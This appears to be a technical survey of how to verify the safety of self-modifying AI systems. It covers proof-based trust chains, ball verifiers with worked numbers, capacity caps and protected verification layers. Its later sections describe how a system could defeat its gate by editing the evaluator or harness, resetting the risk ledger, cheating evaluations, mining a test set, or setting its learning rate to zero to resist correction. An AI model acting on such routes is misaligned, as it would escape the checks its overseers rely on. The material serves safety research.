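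Call a theory 2-consistent if it proves no false statement of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, this condition holds", where a computer can check the condition for any given x and y. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) starts from the fact that no program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next to be 2-consistent. An agent that trusts everything its successor's theory proves must also trust its proofs of such "there is an x" statements. So if a program can list the theories of an endless chain of such agents, some of those theories prove something false.

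Fallenstein found a sound chain of theories by requiring less trust. Each theory proves that the next is consistent, which is enough to justify trusting the next theory's proofs that something never happens. Suppose the next theory proves that a system never does harm, but the system does harm at step 1,000. The next theory could also prove that this harm occurs by calculating the first 1,000 steps, so it would be inconsistent. An incumbent that knows the next theory is consistent can therefore believe its proof that the system never does harm. This works only if a computer could calculate the environment step by step.

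The trust in this chain doesn't cover the claim that someone will eventually press a button, since no finite calculation could refute that claim. An agent therefore can't use the chain to justify putting off pressing the button forever.

Fallenstein and Soares show that the same chain can support decisions about expected utility if later rewards count for less. Let γₜ be the weight of step t, with the weights adding up to a finite total, and let uₜ(a) be the expected utility at step t if the agent chooses action a now, on a scale from 0 to 1. Action a is at least as good as the default d if, for all whole numbers m and n,

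γ₀u₀(a) + … + γₘuₘ(a) + (γₘ₊₁ + γₘ₊₂ + …) ≥ γ₀u₀(d) + … + γₙuₙ(d).

The left side assumes the best possible outcome for a after step m, and the right side counts nothing for d after step n. If a is worse than d, the comparison will fail for some finite m and n. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and each step has utility 1 once the agent has pressed the button. With m = 0 and n = 1, the left side for waiting is 0 + 1/2 and the right side for pressing now is 1/2 + 1/4, so waiting fails the comparison.

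### Parametric polymorphism

In both of these endless chains, the agent must move to a new theory each time it approves a successor. Another method, parametric polymorphism, lets every version use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ for a whole number whose value it leaves open. For every statement φ, it has this axiom:

if κ > 0 and the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

Suppose the gate accepts an action only with a proof that it causes no harm for κ steps. An incumbent wants to hand over to an exact copy of itself. If κ is 0, it has nothing to prove. Otherwise, it first proves that the handover itself, which takes one step, is harmless. It also knows that the copy will act only with a proof that its action causes no harm for κ steps. From the axiom, the incumbent can conclude that there will be no harm for κ − 1 steps after the handover. Together with the handover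 step, this makes the κ harmless steps that the gate requires. The copy, and each later copy, can use the same argument for its own successor.

This theory is sound for every value of κ. When κ is 0, the new axioms have no effect. If the axioms are true when κ is k, everything the theory proves is true for that value. A proof of φ(κ) therefore guarantees φ(k), which is what the axioms state when κ is k + 1. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the agent concludes something slightly weaker than what its copy proved.

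This small loss also prevents procrastination. If the agent needs a proof that the button gets pressed within κ steps, it can't justify waiting, because waiting fails when κ is 0 and the agent can't rule out that value. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* concludes that parametric polymorphism and a modified waterfall both escape the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, and therefore looks for harder tests.

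In one scenario, an agent facing a difficult decision sees a copy of itself choose an action in the same situation. The agent knows that the copy acts only on proof, so it could save time by taking the same action. With parametric polymorphism, it can't justify this because it can trust the copy for only κ − 1 steps, and its own gate requires κ.

A reader of the post argued that an agent shouldn't always pass this test. Suppose a reliable predictor tells the agent that it is about to take some action. The agent could infer that it must have a proof that the action is safe, and take the action for that reason alone. It could take any action this way without anyone having checked that the action was safe, as in the procrastination paradox. The post's author then specified that the copy must have made its decision without imitating another copy.

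Another test is whether an agent can trust its own past proofs. An agent short of memory writes a theorem in a notebook and reads it a week later. It can infer that it once proved the theorem, but by Löb's theorem it can't generally infer that the theorem is true. Nik Weaver suggested letting the agent act on "this is provable", or on "it is provable that this is provable", just as it would act on the statement itself. This solves the notebook problem, but not the problem of imitating a copy, because the agent doesn't know how many layers of "provable" the copy's proof contained.

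The post also describes agents with such a strict safety requirement that they would destroy themselves rather than continue without proof that they will remain safe. Waterfall agents can avoid self-destruction by creating a slightly different successor, but they would want to create another every time they examined their own code. An agent with parametric polymorphism can leave its code unchanged.

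### Replacing certainty with probability

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem, which concerns proof, doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. The same year, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a system that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities.

A system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities can't know those probabilities exactly. Take the statement "the system gives this statement a probability below 50%". If the system knew that the probability was below 50%, it would be certain that the statement was true and give it a probability of 100%. If it knew that the probability was 50% or more, it would be certain that the statement was false and give it a probability of zero. Christiano and colleagues avoid the contradiction by letting the system know its probabilities to any desired precision,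 but never exactly. It can then give the statement a probability of exactly 50% without being certain whether the figure is slightly lower.

This doesn't remove the danger of too much trust. Fallenstein and Soares report that the system runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems do. The system also requires too much computation to run on a real computer.

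Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. A computer can run it, at least in principle, and it revises the probabilities the longer it runs. Its central requirement is that no simple betting strategy can make unlimited money from its probabilities while risking only a limited amount.

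Garrabrant and colleagues prove a form of self-trust. Roughly, the system's present probability for a statement, conditional on its later probability being above 90%, is at least about 90%. The system can therefore defer to later conclusions that it can't yet predict.

The result holds only in the limit, as the system's thinking time grows without bound, so an operator can't use it to estimate the error at the tenth or the thousandth decision. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note in *Understanding Trust* that the system's early beliefs can be almost anything. The theorem also concerns later stages of one reasoning process, so it doesn't justify replacing that process with a different one.

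### Tiling without proofs

Demski and colleagues study agents that maximise expected utility instead of searching for proofs. They say that a set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. Tiling is a kind of stability, so an agent with a harmful goal could have properties that tile, just as one with a good goal could.

Demski and colleagues' results concern updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An agent that follows it takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. Agents that follow more common theories may regret not committing in advance, which gives them a reason to modify themselves. Demski and colleagues assume throughout that the environment is fair, meaning that rewards depend on what an agent does and not on how its code reaches the decision.

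In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. It then has no reason to modify itself, because it could have chosen the same behaviour directly. But this version doesn't explain trust, since the agent has no later decisions to trust.

A more realistic version chooses one action at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, the agent presses a red or a green button twice, without remembering its first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to its other choice being green, it expects 10q dollars from green and 5(1 − q) dollars from red, so it chooses red when q is below one third. Such an agent would benefit from rewriting itself to press green both times. Any tiling theorem for this version therefore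 has to exclude failures of coordination.

Demski and colleagues prove their main theorem for modifications that force a single later choice. The alternative is to leave the code alone and let the agent choose when the time comes. The forced choice can't be better than the best possible combination of present and later choices. If the agent expects its later decision to do at least as well as that combination, it doesn't prefer to modify itself.

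Most of the work here depends on assuming that the agent has this expectation. The agent needn't know which action it will choose later, but its estimate of that action's value must be at least as high as if it did. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They think this almost violates the principle that an agent can't predict its successor. They also consider the limit of one forced choice per modification severe, and describe all their results as mathematical sketches.

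*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an online research note, relaxes the assumption. If the agent's estimate of its later decision can be too low by up to ε, no modification appears more than ε better than leaving the code alone. The error isn't magnified, but an agent that acts on any preference, however slight, may still modify itself. To rule this out in the long run, the error must shrink towards zero for all available modifications together.

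Demski and colleagues hope to get such estimates from a form of logical induction. They conjecture that a few extra conditions, such as requiring the expected values of two quantities to add up correctly, would be enough to prove a more realistic theorem. They haven't proved one, partly because it is unclear what should count as an observation when an agent learns by thinking for longer.

### Whether the obstacle affects the Gödel machine

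Fallenstein and Soares treat the Gödel machine as an agent whose default is to carry on as a Gödel machine. They argue that if a rewrite leaves the machine with a proof searcher that uses the same theory, the machine can't rule out that its successor will derive a contradiction and use it to justify a disastrous rewrite. This is because the machine can't prove that the theory is consistent.

Keeping the current software has the same problem, with the opposite effect. If the theory is contradictory, the current software might happen to use the contradiction to justify the best possible rewrite. The machine can't rule this out either, so it can't prove that the rewrite it has found is better than waiting. Fallenstein and Soares say one way to avoid this is to accept only successors with weaker theories, but they consider that undesirable.

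On another reading, the obstacle is narrower, because whether the machine needs to trust its own theory depends on the rewrite. Schmidhuber's target theorem compares the utility of switching with that of waiting, and doesn't require a proof that the theory is sound. His optimality theorem assumes that the theory is consistent.

The machine needs no such trust in the earlier example where it deletes its proof searcher, because without a searcher, no later proof can change what it does. The limit on what it could gain by waiting is based on the fastest possible rate of work, which applies to any program, including one that the machine adopted because of a contradiction.

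The machine can also prove that the rewrite allowing 990 tasks is an improvement if the new software has no searcher. If the new software has one, the machine must rule out later rewrites that would reduce the total, which leads to the Löbian obstacle again. The machine can't prove that even a faster searcher is better, because if the theory were contradictory, the machine might find the contradiction sooner.

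The machine's limited lifetime helps only a little. It could in principle check every proof that its successor will have time to write, but this would take about as long as running the successor. Limiting proof length doesn't remove the difficulty by itself either, since Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length.

The obstacle therefore blocks only the Gödel machine's rewrites whose value depends on what later proofs will lead the machine to do, but these include most of the steps in a long series of self-improvements. Because the gate errs on the side of rejection, the obstacle reduces its power but not its soundness.

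### Leaving the theory's soundness to people

A gate can avoid the obstacle if its certificates cover how a candidate makes decisions and people judge whether the theory behind those decisions is sound. Suppose every version must follow two rules. It may take an ordinary action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe, and it may install a successor only if it has a proof in T that the successor's code follows the same two rules.

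The incumbent can read a successor's code and prove that the successor follows the rules, without proving anything about the soundness of the theory T. An operator who believes that T is sound can then conclude something the incumbent can't, which is that the first version's actions are safe, that its successor follows the rules, and that the same holds for every later version. The theory therefore doesn't have to get weaker with each successor, and the number of successors isn't limited.

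In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin similarly proposes that when programming systems can inspect and change themselves, every change must come with a proof. People can then prove properties of the whole system even though it keeps changing.

However, the certificate shows only that a successor follows the rules, so the successor may still be less useful than the incumbent. If the gate also required proof that the successor's later decisions would raise expected utility, the obstacle would return. The system also can't adopt a stronger theory on its own, because a proof in T can't establish that a new axiom is true unless T already implies it. People would have to judge the axiom on other grounds, and an error in their judgement could affect every later acceptance.

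## Limiting how far each change can go

A successor is easier to prove safe when it is almost identical to the incumbent. If the incumbent is safe by some margin, and a small change to its parameters can alter its behaviour only slightly, then every version close enough to it is also safe. One proof covers all these versions, so the gate only has to measure how far each candidate's parameters are from the incumbent's.

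### The ball verifier

Scrivens describes a gate of this kind, called the ball verifier. The main example is a simulated robot that has to cross a square without hitting any of three round obstacles. A small neural network steers it, and θ₀ is the list of the network's parameters. The gate relies on two numbers:

- The safety margin m is the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle over a fixed list of journeys.
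- The sensitivity bound L, known in mathematics as a Lipschitz constant, limits how far the robot's path can shift. If a change to the parameters has length x, no point on any of the journeys moves by more than L × x.

The length of a change, written ‖θ − θ₀‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual parameters. The gate accepts a candidate θ if

‖θ − θ₀‖ < m/L.

The accepted candidates fill a ball of radius r = m/L around the incumbent.

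The gate is sound because, at every moment on every listed journey, the incumbent's robot is at least m from every obstacle. The candidate's robot is at most L × ‖θ − θ₀‖ from where the incumbent's robot would be, and this bound is less than m. The candidate's robot is therefore at least m − L × ‖θ − θ₀‖ from every obstacle, which is more than zero.

In one experiment in Scrivens's companion paper, the network had 240 parameters, the margin was 0.326 and the estimate of L was 44.57, which gives a radius of 0.0073. Adding 0.0004 to every parameter is a change of length 0.0004 × √240, or 0.0062, so the gate accepts it. Adding 0.0005 gives 0.0077, and the gate rejects it. This check took about 0.01 milliseconds, while simulating the journeys took 410. The guarantee covers only the 100 journeys on the list, so a robot that starts somewhere else may still hit an obstacle.

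For a ball of fixed radius r, the more parameters a system has, the less each one can change on average. A random change that alters each of d parameters by about σ has a length of about σ√d, so roughly half of such changes fit in the ball when σ is r/√d. With the radius above, this σ is 0.00047 for 240 parameters and 0.0000073 for a million.

The cut-off also becomes sharper as the number of parameters grows. With 240 parameters, raising σ from 10% below r/√d to 10% above it cuts the share of accepted changes from 99% to 2%. With 147,456 parameters, raising σ from 1% below r/√d to 1% above it cuts the share from practically all to fewer than one in ten million.

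The guarantee depends on the accuracy of L. For controllers of up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens also calculates L from the network's equations and describes the resulting guarantee as unconditional, but this makes the ball much smaller. For the largest controller, the calculated L was 6,533 and the sampled L was 8.5, so using the calculated value shrinks the radius from 0.024 to 0.00003. At the smaller radius, random changes that alter each parameter by about 0.0000002 would fit in the ball only half the time. Scrivens reports a change size of 0.00018 for this controller, which matches the larger radius, so the reported power does not apply to the ball with the calculated guarantee.

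### Infinitely many changes in one ball

Scrivens proves that the ball verifier meets both conditions for safe self-improvement. Its false acceptance rates add up to zero, and its power is the same at every decision, so its total power is infinite. The proof is correct, but infinite total power doesn't imply progress. Every version the verifier accepts lies within r of θ₀, so the system never moves beyond that distance, even after infinitely many changes.

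A fixed ball also limits the total gain. If a change of length x can raise the score by at most G × x, no series of accepted changes can raise it by more than G × r. In an experiment in Scrivens's companion paper, an optimiser searched for better controllers inside one ball. The gate accepted all 200 of its steps, but the score rose only from 0.2287 to 0.2355, or about 3%. By then the system had moved 95% of the way to the ball's edge.

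In a separate test, the gate correctly accepted all 500 random changes. The changes were so small that practically all of them had to fall inside the ball, so a gate that accepted everything would have made the same decisions. Scrivens acknowledges that no gate is needed when every possible change is safe.

### Moving the ball

To get further, the system can adopt an accepted version as the centre of a new ball, which Scrivens calls ball chaining. Moving the centre achieves nothing by itself. Suppose the new centre lies a distance a from the old one. The old measurements guarantee a margin of at least m − La there, so with the same L the new radius is

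(m − La)/L = r − a.

A ball of this radius around the new centre lies entirely inside the old ball. The system can move beyond the old ball only if a new measurement shows that the margin is larger than this worst case, or that L is smaller near the new centre.

After each move, the gate must therefore measure the margin on every listed journey again and find a new bound on L, unless the old bound holds everywhere. If it proves both numbers each time, safety carries over from one ball to the next, however many there are. If it only estimates them, each move carries some chance of error. These chances add up over a long deployment, so the operator needs a risk budget again.

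Scrivens chained ten balls in each of three simulated systems, estimating L every time and dividing the radius by 2.5 as a precaution. The gains in the table are averages over five runs, but the margins and radii come from a single run.

| System | Condition for safety | Gain | Margin, first and last ball | Radius, first and last ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot among obstacles | No collision | 10.4% | 0.357, 0.050 | 0.050, 0.007 |
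| Robot arm | Average reward of at least −20 | 4.31 points of reward | 2.88, 5.61 | 0.074, 0.780 |
| Robot arm with forbidden zones | Staying out of the zones | 3.21 points of reward | 0.046, 0.001 | 0.084, 0.005 |

In the arm experiment, "safe" meant earning enough reward, so the optimiser increased the margin directly as it improved performance. Scrivens nevertheless calls the margin's growth remarkable. In the other two systems, better controllers went closer to the obstacles, and the balls shrank. With forbidden zones, the controller moved only 0.008 further from its starting point over the last three balls, out of a total distance of 0.319. A chain can therefore continue forever and still converge on a nearby point.

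The forbidden zones also exposed a failure in one of the five runs, where the gate accepted six unsafe candidates in 400 checks. The soundness proof rules this out when m and L are correct, so at least one estimate must have been wrong despite the precaution.

### Whether classifiers and verifiers really differ

The ball verifier takes a candidate's parameters and returns a decision to accept or reject, as a classifier does, though Scrivens argues that the gap between classifiers and verifiers is "architectural, not a matter of degree". The impossibility theorem can't apply to every such gate, because then the ball verifier couldn't exist.

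The theorem doesn't apply to the verifier because it assumes that safe and unsafe candidates overlap in their feature values, which happens only when a gate reduces the parameters to a few features. The distance from θ₀ is also a feature, but no unsafe candidate is a small distance from θ₀. A verifier that used only a controller's average parameter and the overall size of its weights would have the same limitation as a classifier, because a safe controller and an unsafe one can share those values.

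The difference therefore seems to be the information available to the gate. One of Scrivens's own experiments supports this. It tested three gates from research on safe reinforcement learning, first with partial simulations of each candidate and then with the full safety check. With partial simulations, the false acceptance rates of two gates added up to 17 and 54 over 200 decisions. With the full check, both totals fell to zero, and total power was 37 and 78. The third gate still made errors with the full check, so information alone isn't enough to prevent them.

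The 18 classifiers failed for more than one reason. Some used only 13 summary features, on which safe and unsafe controllers are likely to overlap. Others used all 240 parameters, which separate the two groups completely. One of these, a deep neural network, classified all 1,000 of its training examples correctly, but on new candidates its false acceptance rates added up to 52 and its power to only 66. The theorem doesn't explain this failure, which probably happened because 1,000 examples were too few to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe controllers in 240 dimensions.

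The comparison between the gates is also uneven because the classifiers judged changes about 30 times as large as those in the ball verifier's test. At the larger size, about 19% of changes to a safe controller were safe. The ball verifier would have rejected every unsafe change, but also nearly every safe one, since Scrivens puts its acceptance rate at that size below one in a million.

A classifier could learn from examples to accept every change shorter than 0.0073, and it would then accept exactly the same candidates as the ball verifier. The two would still differ in the evidence behind each decision. A proof that L is correct covers every accepted change, including untried ones, whereas examples cannot rule out an exception among the changes nobody has tested.

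Scrivens answers the objection that L may be wrong by arguing that a wrong value is an engineering mistake that better estimation can correct, whereas a classifier's errors are unavoidable under overlap. This is a good reason to prefer verification when someone can prove that L is correct. But when L is estimated from samples, the ball verifier also relies on statistical evidence, and its error rate is unknown rather than zero.

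### Tests on language models

The experiments with language models all use estimated values of L. Scrivens tested the ball verifier on GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, by training an adapter with 147,456 additional parameters. The model counted as "safe" if its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its value after training. The test therefore measured whether the model still worked, not whether it behaved harmfully.

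Scrivens sampled 50 changes inside the ball, and all of them were safe. The gate's power was 0.352. At 95% confidence, up to about 6% of the changes in the ball could still be unsafe, because if 5.8% were, a sample of 50 would still have a 5% chance of containing only safe ones.

L was estimated from 100 random directions, and the estimate was multiplied by five for safety. Random directions can miss the dangerous ones in a space with 147,456 dimensions. Suppose the perplexity depends on movement in only one direction. A random change typically moves the adapter in that direction by about 1/√147,456, or 1/384, of the change's length. The highest sensitivity measured across 100 random directions would typically be about 1/140 of the true value, so the estimate would still be 28 times too low after the safety factor. Training is much more likely than random sampling to find such a direction,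 because each training step moves the parameters in a direction that strongly affects the model's predictions.

The radius in this test didn't come from the formula either. The margin was 16.31 and the estimate of L was 0.168, so the formula, m/L, gives a radius of about 97. Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53, half the length of the adapter's parameter vector, and so tested a ball with a radius 38 times smaller than the formula allowed. Of 100 changes outside this ball, eight were unsafe, all at more than 1.5 times its radius. If any of these eight lay within 97 of the centre, the estimate of L was too low. Scrivens's separate formula for models of this type gives GPT-2 a radius of about 0.00018 per layer, enough for three or four training steps.

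Scrivens's companion paper applies ball chaining to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7.6-billion-parameter model, again by training an adapter. Of 200 training steps, 158 stayed inside the current ball, and the gate accepted them without a test. The other 42 left the ball and each triggered a safety check with ten adversarial prompts. The model passed every check. By the end, the model had moved 234 times the radius of a single ball.

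Scrivens reports no detected violations, but the check covered only those 42 versions. In a second run with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 checks, and the final version was unsafe. Either the gate accepted an unsafe version inside a ball, or training continued from one that had failed its check. Scrivens emphasises that about three-quarters of the steps were still accepted because they fell inside the ball, and concludes that the mechanism works with any safety test. But the share of steps that fall inside a ball is not evidence of safety when the centre of the ball may itself be unsafe.

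The margin was also too large. Scrivens obtained a radius of 0.011 by dividing a margin of 1.0 by an L of 90.59. A score of 1.0 appears to mean that the model passed every prompt. But in the second run, a final score of 0.98, or 49 of 50 prompts, counted as unsafe. By that standard, the margin could be at most 0.02, and the radius would be a fiftieth as large.

### A validation margin and a cap on capacity

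The ball verifier limits how far the parameters can move. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) instead propose limiting what the system could ever learn to compute. They introduced the idea in an earlier version, *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, whose title refers to how a change can improve a system's results today but make it worse at learning from data later.

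Their example is a system that uses a polynomial to sort numbers into two groups and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its score. A higher degree fits the available data at least as well, so the score can keep improving as the degree rises. Eventually the polynomial is flexible enough to fit any set of labels, including random ones, so a good fit no longer shows that the system has learned anything.

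The usual measure of this flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree k in one variable, it is k + 1.

Wang and colleagues consider the family of all predictors that the system could reach through changes its own rules would accept. They prove that this family is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. A family is learnable if some fixed number of examples is enough to get close to its best predictor with high probability, whatever the data look like.

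One direction follows from a standard bound on how far measured error can differ from true error. The other has a short proof. If the VC dimension is infinite, then for any number of examples n, the family can label some set of 2n points in every possible way. If we label these points by coin toss and draw the n examples from them at random, the examples reveal at most n of the labels, and the learner can only guess the rest. Its average error is therefore at least 25%, even though the family contains a predictor that makes no errors.

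The theorem concerns the combined family because limiting each version separately isn't enough. A system that replaces one fixed rule with another has only one rule in its family at each stage. But if the rules it can reach include every way of labelling any set of points, the combined family has an infinite VC dimension.

To keep the family learnable, Wang and colleagues propose a gate with two requirements:

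1. The candidate's error on a validation set must be lower than the incumbent's by at least 2ε + τ.
2. The candidate must belong to a family of predictors that the designer fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most K.

Here τ is the smallest improvement worth accepting, and ε limits how far any permitted predictor's measured error on the validation set is likely to be from its true error. In the worst case, the candidate's measured error is ε too low and the incumbent's is ε too high, so a measured improvement of 2ε + τ still guarantees a true improvement of τ.

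The bound ε holds for all permitted predictors at once, so a single allowance for error covers any number of decisions and this gate needs no spending schedule. The gate can reuse the same validation examples, provided the designer fixed the predictor family and the thresholds before looking at the data. It doesn't become stricter over time, but improvement must end because every accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ.

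An operator who collects more data could raise the cap, but Wang and colleagues note that this produces a series of separate guarantees. Each guarantee needs its own allowance, and the series can continue without limit only if the allowances again have a finite sum.

Covering a whole family takes far more data than testing one candidate. Leaving out a constant factor, ε is √((K + ln(1/δ))/n) for n validation examples and an error allowance of δ. If K is 1,000 and δ is 5%, reaching an ε of 0.01 takes about 10 million examples, compared with about 18,000 for a single predictor chosen in advance. Modern neural networks have far more than 1,000 parameters, and their VC dimensions are usually much higher than 1,000 too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such networks often succeed where these worst-case bounds predict failure, but argue that a system that keeps expanding its own family has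 no general guarantee that this success will continue.

### Two small experiments

Wang and colleagues compared the two-requirement gate with less strict ones in a simulation. The system classified artificial data with polynomials of up to degree 30, using 150 training examples and 60 validation examples. The least strict gate accepted any increase in degree that didn't raise the training error.

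The settings make this a poor test of the cap. A polynomial of degree 30 in one variable has a VC dimension of 31, and the cap was also 31. If the researchers measured capacity this way, the cap never rejected a candidate, and any benefit came from the validation margin.

That margin was very strict. With the formula above and the researchers' chosen constant of 0.10, ε is about 0.075, so a candidate had to reduce the measured error by more than 15 percentage points. But 35% of the labels were random flips, so no predictor could have an error below 35%, while one that always gives the more common answer has an error of at most 50%. A candidate could therefore improve on that simple predictor by at most 15 points, and could pass only with some luck on the 60 examples. A gate that accepts almost nothing will avoid harmful growth, as would switching off self-modification.

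The constant was still smaller than the theorem requires. Suppose a family of predictors can label 31 points in every possible way, and the 60 validation examples are drawn at random from those points. Then the measurement for the worst-affected predictor will be off by about 0.27 on average from chance alone.

The other experiment limited training instead of capacity. In ordinary training, each step moves the parameters by at most the learning rate times a constant, so capping the sum of the learning rates keeps the parameters within a fixed distance of their starting point. Wang and colleagues prove that such a cap also limits how much better a system performs on its training data than on new data. Their bound is proportional to M × e^(βM), where M is the sum of the learning rates and β measures how quickly the slope of the error can change. With β at 1, doubling M from 2.5 to 5 makes the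 bound about 24 times as large.

The simulation compared training under a cap of 2.5 with training for 50,000 steps without a cap. At the initial learning rate of 0.01, the capped system would have stopped after 250 steps. The proof doesn't cover a system that chooses its learning rates based on its training data, which a self-modifying system might well do.

### What learnability has to do with safety

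The guarantee from Wang and colleagues concerns average error on data from one fixed source. Capping the VC dimension doesn't make a system safe, because a harmful predictor can belong to a family with a low VC dimension as easily as a harmless one. Their guarantee is also conditional on the gate staying fixed, or changing only in ways that preserve the cap.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) treats safety training, adversarial testing and runtime restrictions as signals that an agent has to learn from. It argues that this feedback becomes ineffective if pursuing higher scores makes the agent resistant to further updates.

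This is a real danger, but the theorem gives only limited support for it. An infinite VC dimension rules out a guarantee that holds for all possible data, but it doesn't show that any particular correction will fail. A finite VC dimension doesn't ensure that corrections work either. If an agent sets its own learning rate to zero, its family of predictors hasn't grown, so it still meets the cap, but no amount of feedback will change it. A gate meant to keep an agent correctable would have to test correctability directly, for instance by checking that each candidate still responds to a sample correction.

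### Fixing the permitted changes in advance

Both gates begin with a set of permitted changes that someone defined before the proposer started work. The choice of set affects how far the system can safely change. For the 240-parameter controller, Scrivens found that allowing changes only to the time constants, which control how quickly the network's internal signals fade, made the safe radius 37 times as large as allowing changes to every parameter.

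The limits can also apply to goals and conduct. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that starts from a small amount of code and improves itself, within boundaries set by its designers, by building models of its environment and of itself. The prototype learned to hold a spoken dialogue by observing people. Such boundaries leave the system much freer than a ball does, but they come with no calculation of how far its behaviour could shift.

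The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers of medical devices, including those that rely on AI software, get planned modifications approved in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application, but other significant changes still need one.

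For example, a plan might let a manufacturer retrain a diagnostic program on data from new hospitals if its sensitivity stays above 85%. Retraining could move the parameters far outside any ball that a designer could verify, so the plan permits much larger improvements than the ball verifier would. But the plan relies on tests, which can accept a bad update by chance. The fixed minimum of 85% limits bio-creep in sensitivity, but the program could still give more healthy patients false alarms unless the plan also limits those.

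## Changes to the test, the goal and the environment

All the gates discussed so far depend on parts of the process that the system must not be able to change freely. A statistical gate needs a valid test and an accurate record of the risk budget it has used. A ball verifier needs correct measurements of its safety margin. Even a Gödel machine, which may rewrite anything, evaluates each rewrite using its current axioms and utility function. If a candidate can alter these parts, it can pass even when the gate follows its rule.

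### The protected verification layer

In the design by Wu and colleagues, candidates may change the model, the training procedure or the task code, but not the protected verification layer. This layer contains the evaluator, the access to confirmation data, the code that computes certificates, and the ledger that records how much of the risk budget the gate has used.

Much of the layer's work is keeping and checking records. In the image-classifier run, for example, the researchers stored a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the accepted weights and checked it before the next round of training. Without such a check, a system could install a different candidate from the one it tested.

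*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) takes a similar approach with an agent that edits its own harness. Such an agent might delete safety restrictions written into the harness, or get the answers during an evaluation without doing the task. The system's safeguards are therefore all outside the part the agent can edit. They include isolated sandboxes, limited network access and a scan of evaluation records for cheating.

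Wu and colleagues' limit on the chance of ever accepting a bad change depends on this protection, so the chance of a breach adds to the risk budget. With a budget of 5% and a 1% chance that some candidate ever gains control of the ledger, the total risk can reach 6%. If every new candidate has some chance of gaining control, the risk of a breach grows with the length of the deployment, as the risk of accepting a bad change does when each test has the same error rate.

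### Resetting the ledger or changing the evaluator

The schedule 0.05/[k(k + 1)] permits a 2.5% error rate on the first confirmation test and a lower rate on each later test. If the system restarts after every test, and each restart resets the ledger to the first test, then every test is permitted a 2.5% error rate. In that case, if every candidate is bad and the gate errs independently at its full permitted rate, the chance of accepting at least one bad candidate is 64% after 40 tests and 92% after 100.

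A ledger that leaves out interrupted tests has the same weakness, because a system could abandon each test that starts badly and try again. Wu and colleagues therefore count interrupted tests as used.

Replacing the evaluator causes a different problem, because the system can get worse even if each evaluator decides correctly. An operator could reserve a risk of 0.05/[m(m + 1)] for the mth evaluator and divide it among that evaluator's tests. This would keep below 5% the chance of ever accepting a change that is bad by the evaluator then in use, but it wouldn't prevent losses that evaluator doesn't measure. Suppose the system scores 80 for accuracy and 80 for speed. An evaluator that measures only accuracy accepts a candidate that scores 81 for accuracy and 60 for speed. Its replacement, which measures only speed, then accepts one that scores 60 for accuracy and 61 for speed. After these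 two changes, the system has lost 20 points for accuracy and 19 for speed.

A fixed evaluator limits this kind of loss even if it is slightly wrong. Cai and colleagues assume that the measured reward is always within e of what the designer really wants, for any task and any output. The true gain over a whole series of changes is then at least the measured gain minus 2e, however many changes the system accepts. If e is one point, the true gain falls short of the measured gain by at most two points. If each accepted change had a new, equally accurate evaluator, the shortfall could be two points per change, or 40 points after 20 changes.

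The condition that the error is at most e for every output is hard to meet. A single loophole that gives full reward to a worthless answer violates it, and a proposer that searches for high rewards may well find that loophole. Operators therefore sometimes need to repair the evaluator. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a system that can edit its own evaluator, but only when the local evaluator's results diverge from those of a real-world one. Each edit is therefore based on outside evidence, although an edit that removes one disagreement could create others.

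### How a test set wears out

A test can lose its value even if nobody changes it, because each result gives the proposer information about the test data. Statisticians call the study of this problem adaptive data analysis.

Suppose a test has 200 yes-or-no questions whose correct answers were set by tossing coins, so no program can be expected to get more than 50% right on new questions. A proposer submits programs that guess at random, and learns only whether each one scores above or below 100. It then reverses all the answers of the low scorers. A random score differs from 100 by about 5.6 on average, so after this step each program is right on about 52.8% of the test questions. A majority vote combines these small advantages and gets about 61% of the test questions right with 25 programs and about 71% with 99, but it still gets 50% on new questions.

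A greedy gate can reveal about this much with each decision. A strict gate reveals less, because it rejects almost every poor candidate. But if the gate reports the result on each question, the proposer can work out all 200 answers from a single test. Its next candidate can then score 100%, which would satisfy the spending schedule at any realistic number of attempts. The schedule limits the sum of the false acceptance rates, but reusing the test has raised the actual rate for this candidate to 100%.

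*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to make test data last longer. The analyst develops a model on training data and can consult the test data only through an algorithm. If the two sets give similar results, the algorithm returns the training result, which reveals very little about the test data. If they differ, it returns the test result with random noise added. The algorithm allows only a limited number of such disagreements.

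### Correcting for reuse

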